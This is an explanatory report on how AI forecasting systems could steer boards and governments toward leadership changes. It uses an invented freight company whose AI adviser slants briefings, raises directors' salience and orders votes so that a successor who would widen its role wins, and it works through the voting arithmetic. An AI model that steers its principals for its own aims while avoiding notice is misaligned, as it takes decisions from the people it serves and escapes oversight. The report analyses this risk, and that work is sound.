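# AI systems that use forecasts to steer institutions and change their leaders

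## The argument and the terms it uses

Companies, investors and governments use AI systems to estimate whether a product will sell, a bill will pass or a minister will last the year. A system that does this well could also estimate the effects of its own reports and advice, and choose what to write based on those effects. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems might do serious harm and how to prevent it, worry that such a system could push institutions in directions their members never chose, and might change who leads them.

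### A board and its adviser

In an invented example, the nine directors of a freight company must decide whether to keep the chief executive. The AI system that advises them reads the accounts, customer complaints and staff surveys, and writes their briefing before each meeting. The chief executive has never trusted it with more than that. The operations chief, who would probably take over, wants it to also set prices and approve spending.

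A forecast is a probability or estimate for an outcome, given present knowledge. For example, the system might estimate a 30% chance that the chief executive will be gone within a year. A conditional forecast is a forecast of what will happen if someone takes a particular action. The system might estimate a 45% chance of removal if its next briefing opens with the late deliveries and a 25% chance if it opens with the healthy cash balance, even though both openings would be accurate.

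Steering means choosing an output or action because of the outcome one expects it to bring about. If the system opens with the late deliveries to make the chief executive's removal more likely, it is steering the board. If it opens with them because they matter most to the business, it is doing its job, even though the directors read the same page and the chief executive's prospects suffer just as much. The definition also covers an adviser who words a memo so that busy people will understand it, which is unobjectionable. Steering is broader than manipulation, which works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning.

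Whether steering is objectionable usually depends on the outcome it aims at and whether the principal would accept that outcome. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system is supposed to act. Here the principal is the company, acting through its board, though in practice the chief executive's office may have written the system's instructions and the operations chief may be its heaviest user. A misaligned aim is a goal that an AI system pursues although its principals did not give it and would not approve of it, such as gaining a wider role for itself. Some aims are harder to classify. A system told to raise profits might conclude that the chief executive stands in the way and start slanting its briefings. The board told it to raise profits but did not tell it to remove the chief executive, and the directors have met to decide whether to approve that removal.

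Leadership change is the removal, replacement or selection of the person or group that directs an organisation or state, by lawful or unlawful means. Coups, elections and board votes all count. The lawful cases deserve as much attention as the unlawful ones, because someone can steer a vote without breaking any rule.

### Knowing that an ouster is likely, and knowing what would cause one

The 30% forecast gives the system nothing to act on, as a real case shows. In August 2026 FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, had its system estimate who would run Meta in June 2027. FutureSearch's *Forecast a Decision* reports that the system gave a 96% chance to Mark Zuckerberg, who controls about 61% of the votes. The system then estimated how particular successors would affect the share price over the following year if they took over within weeks. The median effects ranged from a gain of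 3.4% under Larry Culp, who heads GE Aerospace, to a loss of 4.9% under Meta's own president, Dina Powell McCormick. The system thus estimated whether Zuckerberg would leave and what would happen if he did, but not what would make him leave, which anyone trying to bring about his departure would need to know.

People have treated these questions as one for decades. In *Markets for Telling CEOs to Step Down* (1996), the economist Robin Hanson proposed a special stock market that would cancel every trade unless the chief executive stepped down within a year. If shares there sold for consistently and significantly more than ordinary shares, he argued, the chief executive should take that as a sign to leave. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight objects in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that such prices reflect what tends to accompany a departure, which may differ from what the departure causes.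 The market gives P(A|B), the chance of A given that B is observed, while a decision requires P(A|do(B)), the chance of A if someone brings B about. A low price for shares conditional on the chief executive being fired might only mean that falling share prices get chief executives fired. It might also reflect a rumour that the chair hates the chief executive and would go on to damage the company.

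Letting the market make the decision does not help either. Dynomight imagines two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. The organiser takes bids on heads for each coin, flips the coin with the higher bids, and refunds the bets on the other. A sensible bettor pays more for coin B, because if other people find out that it always lands tails, the bids fall, the coin isn't flipped, and the bettor gets a refund. Coin B can therefore attract higher bids even though it is less likely to land heads. Hanson replied that traders and deciders should use the same kind of conditional, but took no position on the point in dispute, which was the kind that decisions call for.

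FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* uses "conditional" only for observational forecasts and directs customers who control the condition to a separate "decision" tool. In this report, "conditional forecast" always has the causal sense, because steering depends on forecasting the effects of actions.

The system in the boardroom needs two of them. It needs to know how each possible briefing would change the vote, and how the vote would change its own role. Say that it has a 60% chance of a wider role under the operations chief and a 10% chance under the present chief executive. If the briefing matters only through the vote, then opening with the late deliveries instead of the cash balance raises the chance of a wider role by

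(0.45 − 0.25) × (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.10,

or ten percentage points. The original 30% appears nowhere in the sum. And if either bracket is zero, because the directors ignore the briefing or because the successor would treat the system no differently, there is nothing to gain from steering.

FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* lists four conditions under which the company treats a forecast as causal: one party makes the decision alone, the forecaster has the full context, the decision comes soon, and it is hard to undo. A board's decision about its chief executive fits these conditions poorly, because the board can change its mind at the next meeting and knows things that an outside forecaster does not. An adviser's decision about what to put in a briefing fits them better, because the adviser alone settles the wording, does so now, and cannot undo the effect once the directors have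 read it. The adviser may still lack context, such as a private agreement between two directors.

FutureSearch's *Dump the CEO, Thirty Years Later*, published in September 2026, forecasts earnings per share three years ahead at eight large companies, both if the board retains the chief executive for now and if it replaces them. The median forecast was lower under replacement at all eight, though only by two cents at Tesla. At the other seven, the gap was 5 to 12% of the width of the forecast's range from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so the effects were small compared with the uncertainty. In a second run, the direction of the effect was the same for every company except Tesla. FutureSearch treats this stability as a reason to trust the forecasts, but it is a weak reason because a forecaster can repeat the same mistake. By 2029, each company's earnings will be observable under only one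 of the two decisions.

The effect of the question's wording is more relevant here. A month earlier, in *Fire the CEO*, FutureSearch had asked about named successors who would accept the job within weeks, and had forecast gains at several of the same companies. At Intuit, the best candidate raised the forecast share price after a year by 3.0%. In the later exercise, the board fired the CEO first and searched afterwards, and the median forecast for Intuit's share price in 2029 was $418 with a replacement and $431 without. The horizons differ, but FutureSearch attributes the contrast mainly to how each question describes the succession. An adviser that frames the question could therefore influence the answer without writing anything false.

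### The five premises

The concern about the freight company, put as an argument, runs as follows.

1. The system foresees well enough what its possible actions would lead to.
2. It chooses its outputs partly for those effects.
3. Some aims are better served by different leaders.
4. The system has means of moving the people who decide.
5. Nobody notices or stops it in time.

If all five hold, the system will sometimes help to bring about a leadership change that its principals did not knowingly choose.

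"Well enough" in the first premise means only that the system can rank two briefings correctly, even if its percentages are badly wrong. The closest established idea is what the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls strategic awareness in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). A system has strategic awareness if the models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people. Such a system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off.

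The ability to forecast does not by itself lead to steering, but evidence of one is easily mistaken for evidence of the other. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a model's capabilities from its propensity to use them harmfully. Its list of dangerous capabilities includes "political strategy", the social modelling and planning that an actor needs to gain political influence, and gives a high score in forecasting competitions on world affairs as one example. Such a score is relevant to the first premise but not to the second. It is only limited evidence about the fourth, because competitors forecast events that they do not try to influence.

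On the fourth premise, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that in a government or company with a strong hierarchy, it is enough to influence the leaders, who then influence everyone below them. In the freight company, five of the nine votes are enough, and perhaps only two directors are undecided. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), Amazon researchers' catalogue of risky AI behaviours, includes "leadership manipulation", in which a model picks out key decision-makers and tailors its messages to win looser safety measures, faster deployment or wider permissions for itself. One warning sign is that the model gives different stakeholders different information. This also bears on the fifth premise, because directors who never compare their briefings will not see that they differ.

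That entry concerns persuading a leader, whereas the third premise concerns replacing one. A system that could persuade the current chief executive to give it a wider role would have little reason to help remove her. Her removal becomes an instrumental goal, one pursued because it helps achieve a further goal, only if persuasion fails or looks harder than replacing her.

The argument needs every premise to be true, so moderate doubts about each add up. If five premises each have a probability of 80%, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. At 50% each, it is about 3%. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic. In an actual estimate, the probability of each premise should be conditional on the earlier ones being true. A system with excellent foresight would probably also be better at persuasion and at avoiding notice, so judging each premise separately and then multiplying would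 give too low a number.

Most parts of the argument are older than today's systems. In *Superintelligence* (2014) the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six abilities that would matter to an AI trying to gain power. They included strategising, which covered forecasting, and social manipulation, which covered persuading states and organisations to adopt a course of action. Bostrom mentioned hijacking political processes as a possible route to power, but thought it might be needlessly slow for a machine that could build its own infrastructure. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter on these abilities, each counted as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. The same guide quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large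 gain in power. His doubt also applies to company boards, since a system might predict a board's vote perfectly and still be unable to change it.

The conclusion is also more modest than those in the literature it draws on, since changing one chief executive requires far less AI power than disempowering humanity. Carlsmith's chain of premises, set out in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), extends to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, argues that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely strong AI power, and calls the case for expecting that speculative.

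### Three versions of the concern

When an AI system's outputs lead to a leader's removal, the system may have aims of its own, a person may be using it to get the leader removed, or the outputs may have that effect without any person or machine intending it. Bales similarly distinguishes AI systems that seize power, people who use AI to seize it, and a world that AI makes too complex for humans to steer. Shevlane and colleagues also distinguish misalignment, misuse and "structural" risks, but leave out the structural ones because testing a model reveals less about them.

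The versions lean on different premises.

| Premise | System with its own aims | System used by a person | Effect nobody intends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foresight | Needed | Needed, though the user can supply some of it | Not needed |
| 2. Choosing outputs for their effects | Needed | Follows from the user's instructions | Not needed |
| 3. Aims that a different leader would serve | The system's aims | The user's aims | Not needed |
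| 4. Means of moving people | Needed | Needed | Needed, but ordinary trust in the system may be enough |
| 5. Nobody notices or stops it | The principals must miss it | Everyone but the user must miss it | Everyone must miss it |

When a person directs the AI system, the premises that sceptics find hardest to believe are easy to satisfy. The operations chief already wants the job and can ask the system which arguments would work on each director. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use advanced AI to take over a state, argues that the danger exists whether or not developers learn to align AI systems with the goals they choose, because a system perfectly aligned with one ambitious person could be used for a coup. The report is concerned with systems that surpass top human experts at skills such as strategic planning and cyber offence, but winning a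 board vote doesn't require those capabilities.

A forecast can also weaken a leader without anyone intending it, even if the forecast is inaccurate. Suppose the briefing mentions the 30% and a director remembers only that the system expects trouble. She stops defending the chief executive, others notice, and the chief executive's odds get worse. Experiments in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) suggest that people bring their choices into line with an AI system's predictions, sometimes against their immediate financial interest. Predictions from a human expert had an even stronger effect, so this isn't unique to AI. The experiments also left out strategic interaction and social norms, both of which are common in boardrooms. The chief executive is poorly placed to correct the director's mistake. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*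 (2025) observes that when institutions use predictive systems to make decisions, the people they decide about can only respond, appeal or contest. Those people are usually patients or students, but here the chief executive is in the same position.

The versions can also overlap. Forethought considers a case where people stage a coup using AI systems they wrongly believe are loyal, then lose power to those systems. The freight company has a milder form of the same problem, because an operations chief who asks the system for help with two wavering directors may never find out whether it had already been influencing them.

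## Turning a forecast into a plan: a method from political science

An operations chief who wants help with two wavering directors needs to know what would sway them, and FutureSearch's forecasts do not cover that. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has worked on this problem since the late 1970s. His expected utility model forecasts how a group will settle a disputed question, and an analyst can change the inputs to see what would change the outcome. In *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (2011), he calls predictive accuracy "an essential step toward political engineering", by which he means steering on behalf of a client. He considers this the ultimate application of such tools.

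The model was used to forecast leadership changes from the start. According to *Bruce Bueno de Mesquita*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, it was first used to predict who would become prime minister of India after a government collapsed. The CIA later used the model, and in *Judging Judgment* (2010) Bueno de Mesquita lists some of the agency's questions, including who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran and whether a dispute over wage indexing could bring down the Italian government. If the model had predicted that it could, the government's enemies could also have used the forecast to choose which dispute to inflame.

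A forecast about policy can also show that a leader is at risk of losing office. Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst whom Bueno de Mesquita quotes, explains that a parliamentary government falls if it loses on a policy it has backed, so a prime minister whose position is far from the model's forecast is vulnerable. Feder says he and his colleagues predicted the fall of several governments this way over 20 years.

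### How the model works

The analyst lists everyone who will try to influence the decision, including advisers and lobbyists, and gives each of them three numbers. Position is what the person currently says they want, on a scale from one extreme outcome to the other. Influence is how far the person could persuade the others if everyone tried as hard as they could. Salience is how readily the person would drop other things to attend to the question. In *The Predictioneer's Game* (2009), a Carnegie Council talk about his book of the same name, Bueno de Mesquita illustrated salience by saying that his listeners would walk out of the talk to take a call from the president. The person's weight is influence multiplied by salience, because a powerful person who doesn't care about an issue has little effect on it.

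In the CIA's applications, the agency's own experts supplied these numbers. A board of five directors would require only fifteen, and an AI system with access to the board's minutes and emails might estimate them without asking anyone.

The model then takes people in pairs. Suppose director A wants the chief executive gone and director B would rather keep her. A can challenge B, which means demanding that B adopt A's position, or leave B alone. The model compares the expected utility of each choice, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, counting each in proportion to its probability. For a challenge, this is

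EU(challenge) = (1 − S_B) × U(win) + S_B × [P_A × U(win) + (1 − P_A) × U(lose)].

S_B is B's salience, which the model uses as the probability that B resists. With probability 1 − S_B, B doesn't care enough to fight and gives in. If B does resist, A wins with probability P_A, which depends on the power of both directors and the support each expects from the others. U is the value to A of each outcome. For leaving B alone, the formula is

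EU(no challenge) = Q × U(status quo) + (1 − Q) × [T × U(improves) + (1 − T) × U(worse)].

Q is the probability that nothing changes between A and B, which the analyst sets at 0.5 unless better information is available. T is the probability that any change suits A. The model assumes that people who move without pressure move toward the middle of the group, so T is 1 if the middle is between A and B, and 0 if B is between A and the middle. A gains from a challenge if the first total exceeds the second.

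In an example with invented numbers, A values winning at 1, losing at 0, the status quo at 0.5 and an improvement at 0.7, and B's position is on the far side of the middle from A's. Leaving B alone is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.60. If B's salience is 0.5 and A would win 40% of fights, a challenge is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70, so A challenges. If B's salience is 0.9, a challenge is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46, so A holds back. Someone who wants A to succeed could therefore time the challenge for when B is busy with other matters.

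The model repeats this for every pair of people, from both sides, and includes each person's guess about how the other sees the matter. After several rounds of bargaining, the forecast is the weighted median, which is the position where the running total of weights, added up from one end of the scale, passes half of the total weight.

### Changing the outcome without changing anyone's mind

Suppose the freight company's board has asked a committee of five to decide what to do about the chief executive. On their scale, 0 means keeping her and 100 means dismissing her at once. A 50 might mean giving her a year to fix the late deliveries, and a 70 might mean starting to look for a successor now. To keep the calculation short, this example skips the challenges and takes the weighted median of the opening positions.

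| Position | Influence | Salience | Weight | Weight if the last director pays more attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 0.5 | 40 | 40 |
| 30 | 40 | 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 50 | 60 | 0.5 | 30 | 30 |
| 70 | 60 | 0.5 | 30 | 30 |
| 90 | 80 | 0.5, rising to 0.9 | 40 | 72 |

At first the weights add up to 160, so the median is where the running total passes 80. The total is 60 after the second director and 90 after the third, so the median is 50 and the chief executive gets her year.

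Now the system's briefing opens with complaints from customers whom the last director brought to the company. Her salience rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and her weight from 40 to 72. The weights now total 192, and half of that is 96. The running total after the third director is still 90, which is below half, so the median moves to the fourth director, at 70. The committee starts looking for a successor, although no director has changed what they want and the whole briefing may be accurate.

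The median stays at 50 until the last director's salience passes 0.75, when it moves to 70. It also moves to 70 if the chief executive's firmest defender is distracted enough that their salience falls below 0.25. An adviser who sets the date of the meeting might be able to cause that distraction without writing anything about the chief executive.

Someone who can run the model twice with different inputs can find these thresholds. Bueno de Mesquita put a stripped-down version of his software online in 2009. He told the Carnegie Council audience that it could predict but had very little capacity to engineer outcomes, because offering more had seemed "a little risky with apprentices". He reserved a version with much fuller output for registered students and academics. He acknowledged that a clever user of the public version could still do a little engineering. This seems hard to prevent in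 any forecasting tool that lets people edit the inputs.

### Changing the order of the votes

Changing the voting procedure can also change the result. Suppose the full board of nine must choose among the current chief executive, the operations chief and an outsider, and the directors rank them as follows.

| Directors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Present chief executive | Operations chief | Outsider |
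| 3 | Operations chief | Outsider | Present chief executive |
| 2 | Outsider | Present chief executive | Operations chief |

The present chief executive beats the operations chief 6 to 3. The operations chief beats the outsider 7 to 2. The outsider beats the present chief executive 5 to 4. This is a majority cycle, so whichever candidate the board picks, most directors prefer someone else.

If the board votes on two candidates and then puts the winner against the third, the candidate who enters last wins. The operations chief should therefore want the board to choose first between the present chief executive and the outsider. The outsider wins that vote and then loses to the operations chief. An AI system that drafts the agenda could propose this order and give a reasonable explanation, such as that the board should decide whether to look outside the company before it considers internal candidates.

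That works if the directors vote for whomever they like best at each stage. If they look ahead, the two who favour the outsider will see that the outsider would lose the final vote to the operations chief, their last choice. They will back the present chief executive instead, and she will survive both votes. To win when directors look ahead, the operations chief needs a different agenda, in which the first vote is between the present chief executive and the operations chief, and the winner then faces the outsider. The four directors who most want to keep the chief executive can see that she would lose to the outsider, so they settle for the operations chief in the first vote.

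An adviser who wants the operations chief to win can therefore succeed with either kind of board, but has to know which kind it is. In *Fox-Hedging or Knowing* (2011), an essay for Cato Unbound, Bueno de Mesquita argues that game theory is the only method he knows that explicitly requires forecasters to account for people adapting to each other's predictions. His own newer model accounts for this adaptation only in part, because its players look just one round of bargaining ahead.

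Whether cycles occur also depends on how the directors disagree. The economist Duncan Black showed that if the options lie along one line, and each director prefers whichever is closest to their own position, the option nearest the median director beats every other in a head-to-head vote. The order of votes then doesn't change the result, provided the directors vote honestly. So this method would not help when the options range from keeping the chief executive to dismissing her, but it might help with choosing a successor, where one director cares about experience, another about cost and a third about who gets on with the drivers.

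Bueno de Mesquita's book *The Predictioneer's Game* applies the idea to choosing a chief executive. It advises changing the board's voting system to one that suits the preferred candidate. This can work even without a cycle. Hoerner, Mayer and Napel (2025) describe a board on which three groups with 5, 4 and 2 seats choose among five candidates. With the directors' rankings fixed, candidate *a* leads a simple count of first choices. If a director proposes a runoff between the top two, *b* beats *a* by 6 to 5. If the board compares every pair, *c* beats *b* by 7 to 4 and also defeats everyone else.

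Procedure matters more when discussion changes few minds. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) describes simulated groups of advisers played by language models. In one group of five, four advisers leaned toward a safe option and one toward a risky option, and all five held their positions through several rounds. With advisers this hard to persuade, the group's structure and the rule for combining its members' views determined the outcome. Real directors may be easier to persuade than the simulated advisers, in which case the agenda would matter less.

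### How accurate the forecasts are

The best-known figure for the model's accuracy comes from Feder's evaluation of it at the CIA, published in 1995. Bueno de Mesquita reports that the model was right about 90% of the time. Feder also found that its forecasts were exactly right in about 60% of cases, twice the rate of the experts who had supplied its data.

Bueno de Mesquita concedes that most published assessments of the model do not explain how they measured accuracy, and his own account of the CIA figures appears inconsistent. He told the Carnegie Council that the model and the experts disagreed about half the time, and that when they did, the model was right and the experts were wrong. If "right" means exactly right, the model must have been right in that half and in the 30% of cases that the experts got exactly right, for a total of 80% instead of 60%. If it means roughly right, the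 experts were wrong about half the time, although they were supposedly right 90% of the time. The figures are consistent only if "right" means that the model came closer than the experts to what happened.

In *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), Kesten Green, who studies forecasting methods, criticised the 90% figure. The experts had also been right about 90% of the time, so the model seemed to add nothing. Bueno de Mesquita replied that Green had ignored exact hits, which the model made twice as often as the experts. The reply matters for steering because an adviser choosing between two openings for a briefing is looking for a small shift in the outcome, which an only roughly correct forecast could miss.

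Green had also tested the judgement of game theorists, though not this model. In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), 21 game theorists made 99 forecasts about six conflicts. They did better than people who relied on unaided judgement, but worse than people who acted out the parties' roles. Most of their advantage over unaided judgement disappears in the five conflicts where the parties interacted. In those, the game theorists were right 28% of the time and unaided students 27%, according to *Role Play Works*. Someone who wants to predict the outcome of a board meeting may therefore do better to have people role-play it than to use game theory.

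The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for his research on how badly experts forecast politics, objected that beating individual experts is not impressive, since averaging their opinions routinely does so. In *Judging Judgment*, Bueno de Mesquita answered partly with a test of how democratic about 100 countries would become. He gave his newer model data from 1980 only, estimating some of the inputs from selectorate theory, his account of how leaders stay in power. He then compared its forecasts with the assumption that nothing would change. On a scale of 0 to 100, the model had a mean error of 16 points from 1981 to 1990, compared with 8 for the assumption. From 2001 to 2008, the model's mean error was 19 points, compared with 29 for the assumption. The model did better in the later period because the world had moved away from its 1980 levels of democracy, not because the forecasts had become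 more accurate. Bueno de Mesquita already knew about this change when he ran the test.

Forecasts made in advance are more convincing, and the Carnegie Council talk contains several. Bueno de Mesquita said in October 2009 that the coming climate summit in Copenhagen would produce a feel-good agreement without force, which fairly describes the non-binding accord that followed. He also said that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would step down, probably within two years, and that much more moderate clerics would replace him. Khamenei did not step down. One miss is little evidence of the model's overall accuracy, but a wrong forecast of a leader's departure would harm anyone who had planned around it.

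The most systematic comparison uses decisions of the European Union. Robert Thomson and colleagues collected 162 disputed issues for *The European Union Decides* (2006), and found that the expected utility model did much worse on them than it had in Feder's cases. In the same volume, Christopher Achen found that an average of the governments' opening positions, weighted by influence and salience, did at least as well as any of the complex models. Bueno de Mesquita later tested his newer model on the same issues, and on nine others for which he had fuller data. The newer model adds a number for resolve, which measures whether a player would rather reach an agreement or hold out. *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* reports these median errors, in points on a scale of 0 to 100, with every government given equal influence.

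| Method | Nine issues with data on resolve | All 162 issues |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility model | 18.5 | 20.5 |
| Newer model | 7.7 | 12.7 |
| Weighted median of opening positions | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Weighted average of opening positions | 12.5 | 14.4 |

The newer model did well on the nine issues, but that is a small sample, and the result depends on knowing each government's resolve. When Bueno de Mesquita set everyone's resolve to 50, the median error on those issues doubled to 16 points. He had to use the same setting for the full set of 162 issues, where the newer model and the weighted average had almost identical mean errors of 22.8 and 22.5 points. A bargaining model by Schneider and colleagues had a lower mean error of 19.5 points.

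Bueno de Mesquita defends his models by arguing that the European Union is the wrong place to test them. They concern negotiations in which someone might use coercion, while European governments meet repeatedly and trade votes across issues. He told *Publishers Weekly* (2009) that wars, corporate mergers and party decisions are "all the same problem", but a company board only partly fits the kind of negotiation his models cover. Like European governments, directors work together for years and do each other favours. But they rarely dismiss a chief executive, and when they do, someone may well threaten to resign or sue.

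The choice between the average and the median matters a good deal to anyone trying to steer the freight company's committee. Raising the last director's salience moved the weighted median by 20 points, from 50 to 70, but it moves the weighted average only from about 51 to 58. If the committee behaves like the European Union as a whole, where the average was the better guide, the adviser gains about a third as much as the median suggests. A board's decisions may be more like the 37 issues on which the governments had no existing policy to fall back on. On those issues the weighted median had the lowest median error of all, at 5.0 points against 8.6 for the weighted average, although their mean errors were nearly equal.

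These European tests all compare a forecast with what happened. No researcher raised a government's salience to see whether the outcome changed, so the tests cannot show whether doing so would work. High salience might accompany dismissals without causing them, if directors start paying attention only once they hear that the chief executive's support is collapsing. Comparing how boards vote after different briefings would provide better evidence. A consultant may see only a handful of such votes in a career, but a single AI model could brief thousands of boards, and anyone who recorded its briefings and the votes that followed could begin to test whether raising salience changes the outcome.

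## How well AI systems foresee human decisions

Without such a record, the best evidence on the first premise comes from forecasting contests, in which AI systems and people estimate the probabilities of future events. Most of the AI entrants, or bots, are language models that can search the news, paired with software that combines several attempts at each question.

### Contests with professional forecasters

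Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs contests called FutureEval, in which ten professional forecasters face the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. The bots cannot see the professionals' answers. On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities, and the bot team's score is

100 × ln(p_bots / p_pros),

where ln is the natural logarithm and each p is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. If the professionals gave 60% to an event that happened and the bots gave it 49%, the bots score about −20.

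The bot team's average score was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a summer average of −0.26, which is like forecasting 59.8% where the professionals forecast 60%. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

A company that buys an AI system may not get one this good. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems, so the difference may not last.

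In September 2026, AI systems took first and second place in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI system had won it before, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026), written while the contest was still running, compares such results to exhibition matches. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company whose bot competes in the Cup, so he has no obvious reason to play down these results.

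The other main comparison is ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of forecasting questions run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In the paper that introduced it, *ForecastBench* (2024), expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model. The institute later projected in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that around November 2026 AI would catch up with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. In July 2026 it announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably already caught up.

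ForecastBench publishes an index equal to 100 × (1 − √Brier). The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Answering 50% to everything scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster and 68.8 for the best AI systems, and calls this level much better than guesswork and much worse than omniscience. Part of the gap to 100 may be unavoidable. If someone gives each of many events an 11% chance and 11% of them happen, that person also scores about 69, and nobody could do better without information that helps distinguish the events that will happen from those that won't.

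The claim of parity has weaknesses. The superforecasters answered different questions in 2024, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. Many questions also come from prediction markets, and the forecasters being tested are given the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August did worse than that price on market questions, and that none reliably beat it. A system steering the freight company would have no such price to copy, because nobody runs a prediction market on the company's board. The FutureEval results are more reassuring on this point, since the bots there could not copy the professionals' forecasts.

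### Elections, resignations and dismissals

None of these averages measures how well AI systems forecast changes of leader. Metaculus's spring questions covered 17 topics, including politics and elections, but its analysis does not give scores by topic. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, give results by topic for four older models, which answered 25 questions on each of six topics without access to search. The models were right on 64 to 72% of questions on politics, 84 to 88% on geopolitics and 40 to 56% on finance. With only 25 questions per topic, the gap between the best and worst model on politics was two questions. Flahavan, in *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*, describes a larger test on 464 Metaculus questions, in which models also did better on politics than on economics.

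Karkar and Chopra then added up to ten news extracts to each question. GPT-5 improved on politics, from 64% to 72%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 68% to 64%. One recurring mistake was treating rumours as facts. A model that had correctly answered that US tariffs on China would not pass 150% by the end of June changed its answer after reading headlines that called a rise likely. A system with this weakness would predict resignations poorly, because there are also rumours about many leaders who stay.

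The share of correct answers is a misleading measure of how well a forecaster predicts dismissals. If boards dismiss 3 in 100 chief executives a year, a forecaster who always answers "stays" will be right 97% of the time but will identify none of the three who are dismissed.

*A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), a report by Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, compares people with three AI forecasters on questions closer to this section's subject. One question was whether a senior military leader would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post in 2025 or 2026. Metaculus's human forecasters put the probability at 7%. Preseen put it at 100% and FutureSearch at 99%, because both had found that Nancy Lacore, a former chief of the Navy Reserve, had already filed to run for Congress. Mantic did not mention her and put it at 24%.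 Preseen and FutureSearch had done better research on the present, and an AI adviser with access to a company's emails would have a similar advantage over its directors.

Such research can also go wrong. Preseen gave a 98% chance that a state had repealed its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, based on evidence that Bright Line Watch considered insufficient. The Metaculus forecasters gave 3%. The three AI forecasts gave a 26% to 42% chance that at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or the Senate would refuse to concede after the November 2026 elections. The Metaculus forecasters gave 17%, and political scientists' forecast, corrected for their past pessimism, was 14%. AI systems that match people on average can still disagree with them, and with each other, about how politicians will behave when they lose.

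### Simulating particular people

An adviser choosing how to open a briefing needs to know how particular directors would react. Green found that people who role-played a conflict predicted its outcome more accurately than game theorists did, and a language model can now play every role in such an exercise.

The strongest results are for predicting how groups respond. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) covers 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects. GPT-4 simulated how different kinds of people would answer after reading each experiment's text. Its predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, where 1 would be a perfect linear match, and of 0.90 for unpublished experiments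 that the model could not have seen in training.

This result is more relevant to steering than any forecasting contest, because the experiments measured the effects of a text. But the correlation is high partly because the experiments were very different, some on subjects where opinions shift easily and others on subjects where they hardly move. An adviser, by contrast, compares two versions of one briefing. The nearest equivalent is a megastudy, which tests many messages aimed at the same outcome, and the model predicted those results less accurately. The participants were also strangers answering a survey, who didn't have to face colleagues afterwards.

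In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues used a language model to simulate individuals. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours, and the model then used the transcript to answer a long social survey as that person would. Its answers matched about 69% of the person's own. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched about 81% of their earlier answers. The paper divides the first figure by the second to report an accuracy of 85%. Simulations based only on demographics such as age and sex reached about 71% on the same measure. The interview-based simulations predicted behavior in economic games less accurately than survey answers.

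A later test was less encouraging. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built simulations of people who had already answered hundreds of questions, then compared each person's answers with the simulation's in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The average correlation was only about 0.2. The two papers can both be right, because a simulation can match most answers without identifying who dissents. If 80% of people agree with a statement, a simulation that always predicts agreement will match 80% of answers. The freight company's adviser needs to know who will dissent, since perhaps only two of the nine directors are undecided.

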